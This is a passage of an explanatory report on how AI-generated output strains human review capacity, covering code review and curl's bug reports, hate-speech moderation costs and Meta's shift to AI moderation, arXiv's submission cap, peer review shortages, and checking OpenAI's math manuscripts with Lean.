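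The available figures on incidents, in which a fault disrupts a running service, come from companies describing themselves. Honeycomb sells software for monitoring such services. Its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as AI came to write over 80% of new code, and that incidents grew roughly in proportion. These figures suggest that the average change was about as risky as before, but Honeycomb's customers would still have faced more incidents in total.

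Software companies often track how many changes are merged and how long each one waits because both are easy to measure, but neither measures quality. A team can merge more changes by writing better code or by reading less of it. Waiting time is just as ambiguous. In the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the median time to merge an agent-written change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. That increase alone would look like a decline in performance, but the share of these changes that nobody reviewed fell sharply over the same period.

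Rejections are also a poor measure of bad code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent-written pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. Others may be rejected because someone has already solved the problem another way.

### Review time as a shared resource

In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts to study how programmers describe the burden of AI slop, meaning low-quality AI output that looks competent. They used AI to label the posts by theme, and one of the researchers checked every label. They mainly concluded that AI slop creates a tragedy of the commons.

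In a tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource because each user gets the whole benefit and suffers only part of the harm. In code review, the shared resource is reviewers' time. A contributor who submits an unchecked AI-written change may gain a finished task or a better-looking profile, while somebody else has to work out whether the change is any good. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. A reviewer complained of being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Others felt that authors were using their comments as free prompts by pasting them into the AI.

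The posts explain how this happens but can't show how common it is. The researchers searched for "ai slop", a phrase used mostly by people who are already annoyed, and they left out one thread because it was about using AI successfully. The posts also date from 2025.

The theory fits companies less well than open source, where anyone can publicly submit work and volunteers do much of the reviewing. A company can make authors responsible for the work they create for reviewers. Some programmers described such rules, such as refusing pull requests of more than 500 lines or requiring authors to review their own code first. Open-source maintainers have less power over the strangers who submit code. In *AI Slop and the Software Commons (2026)*, the same team makes proposals for contributors, reviewers and toolmakers, adapted from the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how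 communities protect shared resources such as fisheries.

Few projects had written rules about agents when they arrived. Gao and colleagues checked a sample of documents from 145 repositories that mentioned agents, and found guidance on using them in only 19. Most of this guidance asked contributors to disclose AI use. SQLite, a widely used database, has a stricter rule against accepting agents' code, quoted in Willison's *sqlite AGENTS.md* (2026). Its developers will still read a concise pull request as a demonstration and then write the change themselves. This protects their understanding of the code but takes more of their time for each change they adopt.

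### How curl responded

The best-documented case of an overwhelmed project is curl, where the problem was bug reports rather than pull requests. A small team maintains the program, which transfers data over networks and has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. From 2019 the project rewarded reports of security flaws, paying over $100,000 in total for 87 real ones. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described AI's effect on this reward program in blog posts including *The pressure* and *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

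Before AI-written reports became common, about 15% of the security reports submitted to curl described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, so maintainers had to read more than 20 reports, on average, to find a real one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site about free software. He added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned people who sent bad reports, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports.

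The false reports soon mostly stopped, but the overload got worse. By April, 15 to 16% of reports were again real vulnerabilities, and the volume was about double that of 2025. Almost every reporter now used AI, which had become good at finding flaws. Ending the rewards may have discouraged careless reporters, but it probably doesn't explain the improvement, since maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

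Better reports can mean more work for reviewers. Suppose curl used to receive 100 reports in some period, five of them real, and now receives 200, of which 30 are real. The share of real reports has tripled, from 5% to 15%. Maintainers can dismiss a false report once they have disproved it, but for a real one they have to write a fix, trace when the flaw appeared and publish a warning. If a false report takes one hour and a real one takes eight, the workload rises from 135 hours to 410. These figures are illustrative, but they show why removing slop doesn't necessarily solve the shortage of review capacity.

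By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending nearly all day on them. The project then closed its reporting form from July 1 to August 3, as *curl summer of bliss* (2026) had announced. A pause gives people rest, but flaws that others have found stay unfixed in the meantime.

In October, curl began handling flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that outsiders could help to assess and fix them. This adds reviewers without reducing the work per report. It also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, which is why curl still handles serious flaws privately. Maintainers have become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability as well, since an ordinary bug doesn't need a formal warning. And curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words instead of pasting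 in long AI-written text. (A later section covers proof requirements and limits on submissions.)

In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities at once. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and following the advice in the last one would have created the flaw it described. So 41 reports identified real problems, but no user had ever run into most of them. The team still couldn't safely ignore the service, because it had also found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years.

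curl may not be typical. During 2025, comparable projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Node, saw little or no increase in reports. Stenberg also said in January that curl had not yet had the same trouble with pull requests.

### What newer agents change

Most figures for agents' code cover systems from the first seven months of 2025. The repair study included only 63 changes by Claude Code, too few to draw conclusions about it. At curl, the share of AI-assisted reports that described real vulnerabilities tripled within months, and code-writing agents have improved quickly too. The finding that agents' code needed repair 1.6 times as often is therefore a poor estimate for today's agents. Their code may need repair less often on the same tasks, but people also give better agents harder tasks, where mistakes are easier to make and may be harder to spot.

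Some developers already review selectively. In July 2026, Willison reported that an AI agent was landing 65% of product changes for the team behind Claude Code. People still reviewed critical changes by hand, while the team relied increasingly on automated review for others. (A later section examines how well AI reviewers work.)

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every stated goal of review faster than people can, and that most mandatory human review is hard to defend. It would keep human review for long-lasting design decisions, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given.

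The argument is strongest for defects in routine changes, since tests and AI reviewers can catch many of these defects and people were already merging some routine changes unread. It is weaker for shared understanding, because developers who never read the code may not know what to ask, even if an agent can explain any change to them. They also need some understanding of the system to recognise which changes are exceptions.

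## Content moderation

Posting on social media takes almost no effort, so long before generative AI, platforms had more material than people could read. That makes moderation the longest-running large-scale case of the review bottleneck. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) covers a single day in September 2022, when users posted roughly 100 million original tweets in eight major languages. Reading each of those tweets once would take about 120,000 moderators working eight-hour shifts at 100 tweets an hour.

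Platforms moderate posts in stages. Software first scores each post by how likely it is to break the rules. The platform automatically removes the clearest violations and queues doubtful posts, along with many that users have reported, for human review. A moderator then leaves the post up, removes it or makes it less visible, and the author can appeal. A post that breaks the rules but gets a low score may never reach a moderator unless someone reports it.

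### An audit of one day on Twitter

Another team had collected all 375 million public tweets from those 24 hours, including retweets, about ten minutes after each was posted. Tonneau and colleagues sampled 45,000 original tweets from this set for each of eight languages and four countries, 540,000 in total. Two-thirds of each sample was random, and the rest was weighted towards tweets that had quickly attracted likes, replies or shares. Three native speakers labelled each tweet under Twitter's policy, which banned attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion or gender.

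In random samples of tweets in eight languages, 706 of 240,000 (0.29%) were hateful. Five months later, 80% of these were still online. The data don't show whether Twitter or the author deleted a tweet, so Twitter may not have removed all of the other 20%. Account suspensions, which only Twitter could impose, explain 8.6 percentage points. Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users with a hateful tweet in the sample and 8.2% of the others.

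Twitter enforced other rules much more than its rules on hate. Scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, after adjusting for differences between tweets and accounts. The figure was 17 points for adult content and about zero for hate. Scams often come from automated accounts, which are easier to spot, but most of the gap remained after adjusting for signs of automation. Violent hate disappeared no more often than other hate, although with only 60 violent tweets the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about 15 points.

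The sample leaves out any hateful tweets that Twitter deleted in the first ten minutes. A search for nine explicit phrases found five openly violent tweets that were still up after ten minutes, so Twitter didn't catch everything that early, but the search doesn't show how much it did remove. Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month after the tweets appeared, so the five-month result reflects moderation under both the old and new management.

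### Poor classifiers that rank well

Hateful tweets are so rare that they are hard to detect automatically. If a classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of harmless tweets, only about 10% of the tweets it flags are hateful, because harmless tweets far outnumber hateful ones.

Tonneau and colleagues tested how well open-source classifiers, the commercial tool Perspective API and OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 detect hateful tweets. None had both high precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) and high recall (the share of hateful tweets that are flagged). GPT-5.1 had high recall, but it flagged many more harmless tweets than hateful ones. Among the 0.5% of tweets that the best classifiers scored as most likely to be hateful, 38% were merely offensive, meaning they used insults or profanity without attacking a protected group.

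The GPT-5.1 result is weak evidence of what language models can do now. Newer models are stronger, and the researchers tried only one prompt, which told the model that hate speech often includes "subtle or implicit negativity". This standard may be broader than the one the human labellers used. The labellers also agreed only moderately with one another, so even an excellent model would have disagreed with many of their labels.

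The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, where roughly one tweet in 22 was hateful, compared with one in 340 overall. Moderators who read only those top-scoring tweets would find far more hate per hour. They would probably also miss a smaller share of the hateful tweets they read, since people overlook rare targets more often.

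### Simulating more moderators

The researchers then simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people judge those at the top. If M moderators each review r tweets an hour for h hours, and each tweet needs k reviewers, the team can judge this many tweets a day:

M × r × h / k

In the main simulation, each moderator reviewed 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and three moderators reviewed each tweet, so each moderator added about 267 tweets to the daily total. The ranking multiplied a tweet's hate score by the logarithm of one plus its engagement, which was the number of likes, replies and shares it received in the first ten minutes. Engagement served as an estimate of how many people would see the tweet.

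Ranking tweets by engagement saves moderators a lot of work because a few tweets get most of it. Two-thirds of hateful tweets had no engagement in the first ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of all engagement with hateful tweets.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated hate speech moderation on Twitter using the moderator numbers by language that the company, by then renamed X, first reported in 2023. They assumed that 31% of moderators' effort went to hate speech. The simulated teams prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across six languages. They reduced exposure meaningfully in English, French and German but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Twitter probably had more moderators in 2022, before it cut staff.

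Preventing 80% of exposure to hate in English would cost about $66 million a year, or 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. The table shows how this cost changes with the assumptions about review.

| Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Cost for English, share of revenue | Cost for all eight languages, share of revenue | Moderators on duty each day, all eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 1.3% | 7.9% | 21,665 |
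| 3 | 200 | 0.7% | 4.0% | 10,832 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 7,222 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 3,611 |

### Whether money is the real limit

Tonneau and colleagues call their cost estimates conservative because platforms often use one reviewer per post and expect faster work. But the lower estimates depend on one person with 18 seconds per tweet being as accurate as three people with 36 seconds each. All the estimates also depend on reviewers recognising every hateful tweet they read. If they recognised only 80% of them, they would have to read every hateful tweet that anyone engaged with, however low the software had ranked it, to prevent 80% of exposure.

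The simulation also leaves out wrongful removals. In the plan for all eight languages, moderators judge about 5.8 million tweets a day, at least 5.5 million of them harmless. If they wrongly removed 1% of the harmless tweets, about 55,000 would disappear every day.

The exposure figures are optimistic too, because the simulation ranks tweets partly by engagement that it then counts as prevented. A real platform can't undo exposure in the first ten minutes and would have to predict later views, which is harder. The costs include wages but not training or management.

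The researchers conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. This is fairly convincing for English, where even three times the estimated cost would be under 4% of revenue. It is less convincing for Arabic, which needs at least ten times as many moderators as German for similar results. This is partly because Arabic has far more tweets, but the software also ranks Arabic hate less well. Better ranking would reduce the number of moderators needed, so technical limits still matter.

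The researchers also compare the costs with the largest possible fines, such as 10% of worldwide revenue under the UK's Online Safety Act. But a company deciding how many moderators to hire will care more about the fine it expects to pay, which may be much smaller.

### Nineteen seconds per item

Some moderators work much faster than the main simulation assumes. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) describes interviews that doctoral student Tania Chatterjee held with moderators in India. They typically had to review about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds, while meeting demands for high accuracy. Tonneau and colleagues cite an earlier report that put the usual load at 600 to 800 items a day.

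Chatterjee watched moderators work by screen share and found that they handled quick items first and left complicated ones waiting. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps while making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove posts. As a result, some harmful posts stayed up and some innocent ones came down. Like the patent examiners described earlier, the moderators favoured the decision that took less effort. Chatterjee's interviews explain how these errors arise but don't measure how common they are.

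Nineteen seconds also leaves little time to look for context. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 volunteer Reddit moderators. Most of them regularly left the review queue to check the surrounding conversation, the user's history, or earlier moderation decisions.

### Seeing the same falsehood twice

Moderators may also see the same false claim many times, and people tend to find statements they have seen before more believable. The Debrief's *Study Reveals Online Content Moderators Can Easily Become Victims of Misinformation* describes an experiment that tested this effect on 199 employees of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, in India and the Philippines. The employees rated how interesting headlines were, completed an unrelated questionnaire and then judged whether 48 headlines, 16 of which they had already seen, were true. Seeing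 a false headline twice made them 7.1% more likely to believe it.

The researchers then changed the first question from whether each headline was interesting to whether it was accurate. This removed the effect and, in some participants, reversed it. They found the same pattern in much larger samples of the public in both countries.

The experiment measured belief, not moderation decisions, and many rules, such as those against harassment, don't depend on whether a post is true. For misinformation rules, asking moderators to judge a claim's accuracy the first time they see it could be a simple safeguard, but even a few extra seconds would noticeably lengthen a 19-second review.

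### Deciding which posts to review first

Posts keep gaining views while they wait, so the order of the queue affects how much harm they do. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, describe three rules that platforms use:

- Review the posts most likely to break the rules first.
- Multiply that probability by the post's recent views.
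- Multiply it by the number of views the post will probably gain from now on.

Suppose post A is 90% likely to violate policy and will get 100 more views, while post B is 10% likely to violate policy and will get 10,000 more. Under the first rule, a moderator reviews post A, which prevents an expected 90 views of violating content. Under the third rule, the moderator reviews post B, which prevents an expected 1,000.

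Future views are uncertain, however, so waiting to review a post can reduce harm overall. In an example from Gocmen and colleagues, moderators can review one post per period, and each period brings one text post and one video. Without review, the text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. The video does 3 units in its first period. Half of the videos then do no more harm, while the other half do 6 units in each of the next four periods. Under both rules based on views, moderators always review the new video and never a text post, and the average harm is 10 units per period. If moderators instead review the new text post unless a video from the previous period has become popular, the average falls to 8.

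Gocmen and colleagues turned this idea into a rule that caps a post's predicted views, so that posts with a small chance of a huge audience don't dominate the ranking. They tested it in simulations that combined real YouTube view counts with invented probabilities that a post violates platform policy. The new rule needed 11 to 20% fewer reviewer hours than existing rules to prevent the same number of violating views. Nobody has shown that it would save as much on a live platform, where moderators may also skip the difficult posts at the top of the queue.

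View counts are also an incomplete measure of harm. A threat against one person may be dangerous even if hardly anyone else sees it, so platforms need a way to prioritize severe cases.

### Sending contested cases to a panel

Moderators often disagree about the same post. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi et al., 2024) cites an audit of a Reddit community in which two moderators reached different verdicts on 23% of comments. Having several moderators vote would make decisions more consistent but multiply the work.

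Venire is a system that uses past decisions to predict how each moderator would vote on a case, and recommends a panel only where disagreement is likely. In a simulation with a large set of comments labelled for toxicity, sending a third of cases to panels gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. With a smaller dataset based on a real Reddit rule, panels had to review 60% of cases to achieve this.

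If a panel has three members and each remaining case has one reviewer, these shares mean an average of 1.7 or 2.2 reviews per case, compared with the three that Tonneau and colleagues assumed for every tweet. At the same review speed, their cost estimate for all eight languages would fall from 7.9% of revenue to about 4.4% or 5.8%. The real saving would probably be smaller, because a queue of high-scoring tweets contains an unusually large share of borderline cases.

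Panels reduce the influence of whichever moderator happens to pick up a case, but they can't correct a misunderstanding that the whole team shares.

### Replacing moderators with AI

Tonneau and colleagues recommend having AI rank posts and having people judge them. Large platforms are instead giving more of the judging to AI. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports layoffs of hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain, as the companies turn to AI and move part of the work elsewhere. In November, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) described further cuts at TikTok.

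In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside moderation companies over the next few years. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. Meta plans to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

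Meta reports that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. This is compatible with the Twitter audit, which tested GPT-5.1 on random tweets, because a model that replaces human reviewers mostly receives posts that other software or users have already flagged. The earlier classifier catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If it were applied only to the top 3.2% of tweets, its precision would rise from about 10% to 65%. That assumes its error rates are no higher on those tweets than on others, which is optimistic because many of them are offensive but allowed. Tonneau and colleagues didn't test a language model in this role, so their results can't show that the final decision needs a person.

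Meta's average could also hide large differences between languages or types of post. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that staff told the Guardian the AI often misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes acceptable posts. Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff. These accounts don't show how common the errors are, but they suggest that Meta could publish separate results for languages other than English.

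heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the AI's training data included reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If people decide fewer cases, Meta will have fewer new examples to train the AI on when slang or tactics change, unless it pays people to label posts.

### What appeal rates can show

Appeals are supposed to catch mistakes by both people and software. Meta said in March that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. But *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that users who had wrongly lost their accounts could often appeal only to AI. If the second system makes the same mistakes as the first, it will uphold many wrong decisions.

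The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users contest moderation decisions and to publish figures on the results. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally in the law's first two years. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that very large platforms decided 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and fully or partly upheld 17.7 million of them, or 39%.

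Reversal rates cover only the decisions that users appeal, so they don't measure the error rate of moderation as a whole. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 50 of the removals and the platform reverses 20. The reversal rate is 40%, but the platform has admitted mistakes in only 2% of removals. Nobody has checked the other 950, and some of those may also be wrong. A platform can also lower its reversal rate by rejecting more of the valid appeals.

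The difference between 30% and 39% doesn't show that moderation got worse either. The periods overlap, the second figure includes only platforms that disclosed outcomes, and a few large companies dominate the total. The second figure also covers a period that ended before Meta's announcement in March 2026, so it doesn't reflect the effects of the changes that followed.

Independent bodies see even fewer cases. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes with six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that more than three-quarters of the centre's decisions up to August 2025 went against the platforms. That share includes cases that users won automatically because the platform never sent the disputed content.

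Appeals are especially poor at revealing violations that moderators miss, since the author of a hateful post has no reason to appeal when it stays online. Measuring those errors requires independent labels for a random sample of posts, including posts that nobody reported. Tonneau and colleagues could collect such a sample because Twitter gave researchers broad access to its data in 2022. Platforms have since restricted such access.

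## Research papers and mathematical proofs

Science does much of its filtering before publication, whereas social media platforms usually publish first and moderate later. In peer review, a journal or conference sends each paper to a few experts, who advise whether to accept it. Many researchers also post papers on preprint servers, which publish without peer review. On the largest, arXiv, volunteer moderators only check that submissions meet minimum standards. Reviewers and moderators both struggled as submissions surged in 2025 and 2026. Mathematics saw a similar surge, but a computer can check whether a mathematical proof is correct.

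### Growth before and after AI

arXiv was growing long before AI could write papers. In the table, the total for November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, comes from Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*. The other totals come from Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's own announcement of its new limit.

| Month | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
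|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| November 2022 | 17,271 | 9.5% |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

Growth in arXiv submissions hardly changed in the first two years after ChatGPT's release and then quadrupled. If submissions had kept growing at 10% a year, arXiv would have received about 25,000 papers in September 2026, roughly 15,000 fewer than it did. AI tools probably account for most of the extra papers but not all, since AI research has also attracted more people.

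In *Peer Review Week at JEB*, Cook and Reuter (2026), who edit a biology journal, list several older causes of rising submissions: a growing scientific community, careers that depend on the number of papers published, and journals that make money by publishing more.

### arXiv's cap on submissions

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has let each person submit at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three active submissions at a time. According to Avasthi (2026), who opposes the cap, arXiv counts submissions in all subjects, including rejected ones, but counts a paper only against the person who submits it, not the co-authors. The limit of three active submissions dates from 2024, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), so only the monthly limit is new.

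arXiv has about 300 moderators, so September's submissions came to roughly 135 each, along with almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. CERN Courier reported in July that rejections had increased and that the number of papers held back for a closer look had increased faster. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small share of authors who send in many low-quality papers. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Dietterich said that other people's papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

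Avasthi objects that if a few authors cause the problem, the rule should target them. Under the cap, a lab that finishes three papers after two years of work has to hold one back, while a paper mill (a business that sells fake papers) can spread its submissions across different names. The astrophysics blog telescoper (2026) predicts that large collaborations will do the same. Avasthi also argues that small, unfinished results are worth sharing, and notes that arXiv hasn't said what would lead it to lift the cap.

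These are fair criticisms, but a targeted rule would require someone to decide which authors are abusing the system, and moderators don't have time for that. A cap is easy to enforce but crude, because it involves no judgment about quality. arXiv calls it a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

arXiv's author cap didn't reduce submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, 4% more than in September. Based on the recent trend, the expected rise was about 3%. One month is too short to judge the cap, which may have made access fairer by restraining the heaviest users. But it will save moderators time only if total submissions fall or the papers get better.

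### Conferences and journals short of reviewers

Large AI conferences have responded by recruiting many more reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the AAAI conference received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Its committee nearly tripled to over 28,000 people, so it had more people per paper than before. But little more than a third of them, at most, could have served on the previous committee, though some of the newcomers had presumably reviewed for other conferences.

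*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that ICML, another large conference, received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors for 2026 and had 17,886 reviewers. If each submission needs three reviews, each reviewer would have to write about four. If every author reviewed, each would have to write about one. Many authors are students or work in other fields, so not all of them could review well. Still, the figures support the journal editor Moreno, who argues in *Peer Review at Capacity* (2026) that the main problem is how unevenly researchers share the work, not a shortage of people able to do it.

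Moreno also points out that reviewers repeat work when a rejected paper moves to another journal. ICML accepted 26.6% of submissions. If authors resubmitted each rejected paper until it was accepted, with the same chance of acceptance each time, the average paper would go through review almost four times.

Journals are also finding it harder to recruit reviewers. *Decreasing Reviewer Engagement Trends at Two STFM Journals* (Morley, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) examines invitations to review since 2010. At *Family Medicine*, the share of invited people who agreed to review fell from 71% in 2010 to 42% in 2025. Across the two journals, the share of promised reviews that arrived fell from 90% to 82%. At those rates, an editor who wants two reviews has to send about six invitations instead of three.

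Some journals now reject papers unread because they lack reviewers. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, reproduces a letter from a journal that blamed a dramatic increase in submissions and said it couldn't consider the paper "given our current reviewing capacity". Such rejections shorten the queue, but they improve selection only if editors can identify the weaker papers. The authors will probably send the paper to another journal, which then has to find reviewers for it.

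### Whether reviewers still pick the better papers

Reviewers often disagreed before AI-written papers became common. The NeurIPS machine learning conference has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found that the 2021 committees disagreed on 23% of papers. Repeating the review would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would have disagreed on about 37%, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much.

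The results in 2021 were similar to those in 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold, so growth alone doesn't necessarily make review less consistent. But reviewers who agree can still be wrong, because the same superficial features could impress all of them.

Less experienced reviewers aren't necessarily worse. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, Stelmakh and colleagues (2021) recruited people whom large conferences don't usually invite and guided them through reviewing for ICML 2020. Senior committee members rated their reviews higher than those from the usual reviewers. However, the researchers had selected and supported this small group, and doing the same for thousands of newcomers would be much harder.

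AI has a clearer effect on the common shortcut of judging work by its prose. Writing well used to take effort and skill, so careful prose was some evidence of careful work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested this on papers from three preprint servers. Papers with more complex language were more likely to do well in later peer review if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. The researchers inferred AI use from the text, so they will have mislabelled some papers. Even so, a reviewer who skims for good writing now risks favouring weaker work.

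Other signs of carelessness are easy to check but rare. The Next Web describes an analysis that found a made-up reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, and in one in 277 in early 2026. arXiv now bans authors for a year if they submit text they evidently didn't read. A made-up reference is a good reason to suspect a paper, but a check for made-up references would pass more than 99% of papers, including many weak ones.

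### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that each result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If an expert needed a week to check each manuscript, checking them all would take one person about 14 years.

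The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI revised another 14, for instance to repair proofs or correct statements, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026). Three withdrawals in a day don't establish the error rate, because nobody could have checked all 722 manuscripts by then.

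About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. OpenAI had warned that results without such code might contain errors.

### What a proof checker settles

Lean requires both the theorem's statement and its proof to be written as computer code, and it traces every step back to basic axioms, definitions and earlier results. It can't skip a step that looks routine, as a human referee may do, which can let a sign error survive.

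Until recently, few mathematicians used such checks because writing the code took so long. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. AI can now write the code. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can check their own papers. This moves work from the referee to the author, who can find mistakes before submitting.

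The check is only as reliable as the program that performs it. Lean had a bug this year that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it never accepts a false proof, and it may have other such bugs. That risk is small compared with the risk of the usual method, having one or two busy referees read a long argument.

### Whether Lean proved the right statement

A successful check shows that the theorem in the code is true, but the code might not say what the paper says. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem:

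for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but no one could prove it, so the mistake would be discovered.

Mistakes that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous. Suppose a theorem is about a kind of shape, and the code defines it so strictly that no such shape exists. Any claim about "all" such shapes is then true, because there are no exceptions, and Lean will accept the proof. Someone also has to check that the code doesn't assume the result as an extra axiom, though Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

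A mathematician who knows Lean can often check a theorem's formal statement quickly, but some statements depend on many definitions. Axiom, a company, produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file that states the theorem draws on over 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Reading those lines is far less work than reading the whole proof, but according to Xena, nobody was known to have carefully checked them all. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since many wrong definitions would have made the theorem false.

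Readers also need to find out which result the code covers. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

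Errors in definitions can spread, because mathematicians build new theorems on shared libraries of old ones. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large effort to put mathematics into code but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Checking the definitions that many theorems will depend on is therefore a good use of scarce human attention.

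### New results, credit and importance

Lean can't check whether a theorem is new. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that other people had already published. The website listed the problems as open because its owner didn't know of those solutions. A formal check would have confirmed that the proofs were correct without revealing the mistake. Checking whether a result is new requires searching the literature, which AI can help with, as GPT-5 did here by accident.

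A proof checker also can't settle disputes over credit, because a correct proof can still fail to acknowledge the people whose ideas it uses. In August 2026, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported complaints that earlier OpenAI papers had ignored the field's academic norms. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the usual standards for human mathematicians and would make small updates.

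A correct proof doesn't necessarily help anyone understand why a theorem is true. A mathematician quoted by theHigherGeometer found most or all of OpenAI's papers hard to read even for experts, and expected people to need time to write clear versions. AI may shorten that work too, since a colleague had already asked Claude to rewrite one paper and received a better version. A group of professional mathematicians objected to the whole release, saying that nobody had asked for this work. Their objection raises the question of who should spend time on the results, though it isn't a reason to doubt them.

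### Choosing among correct results

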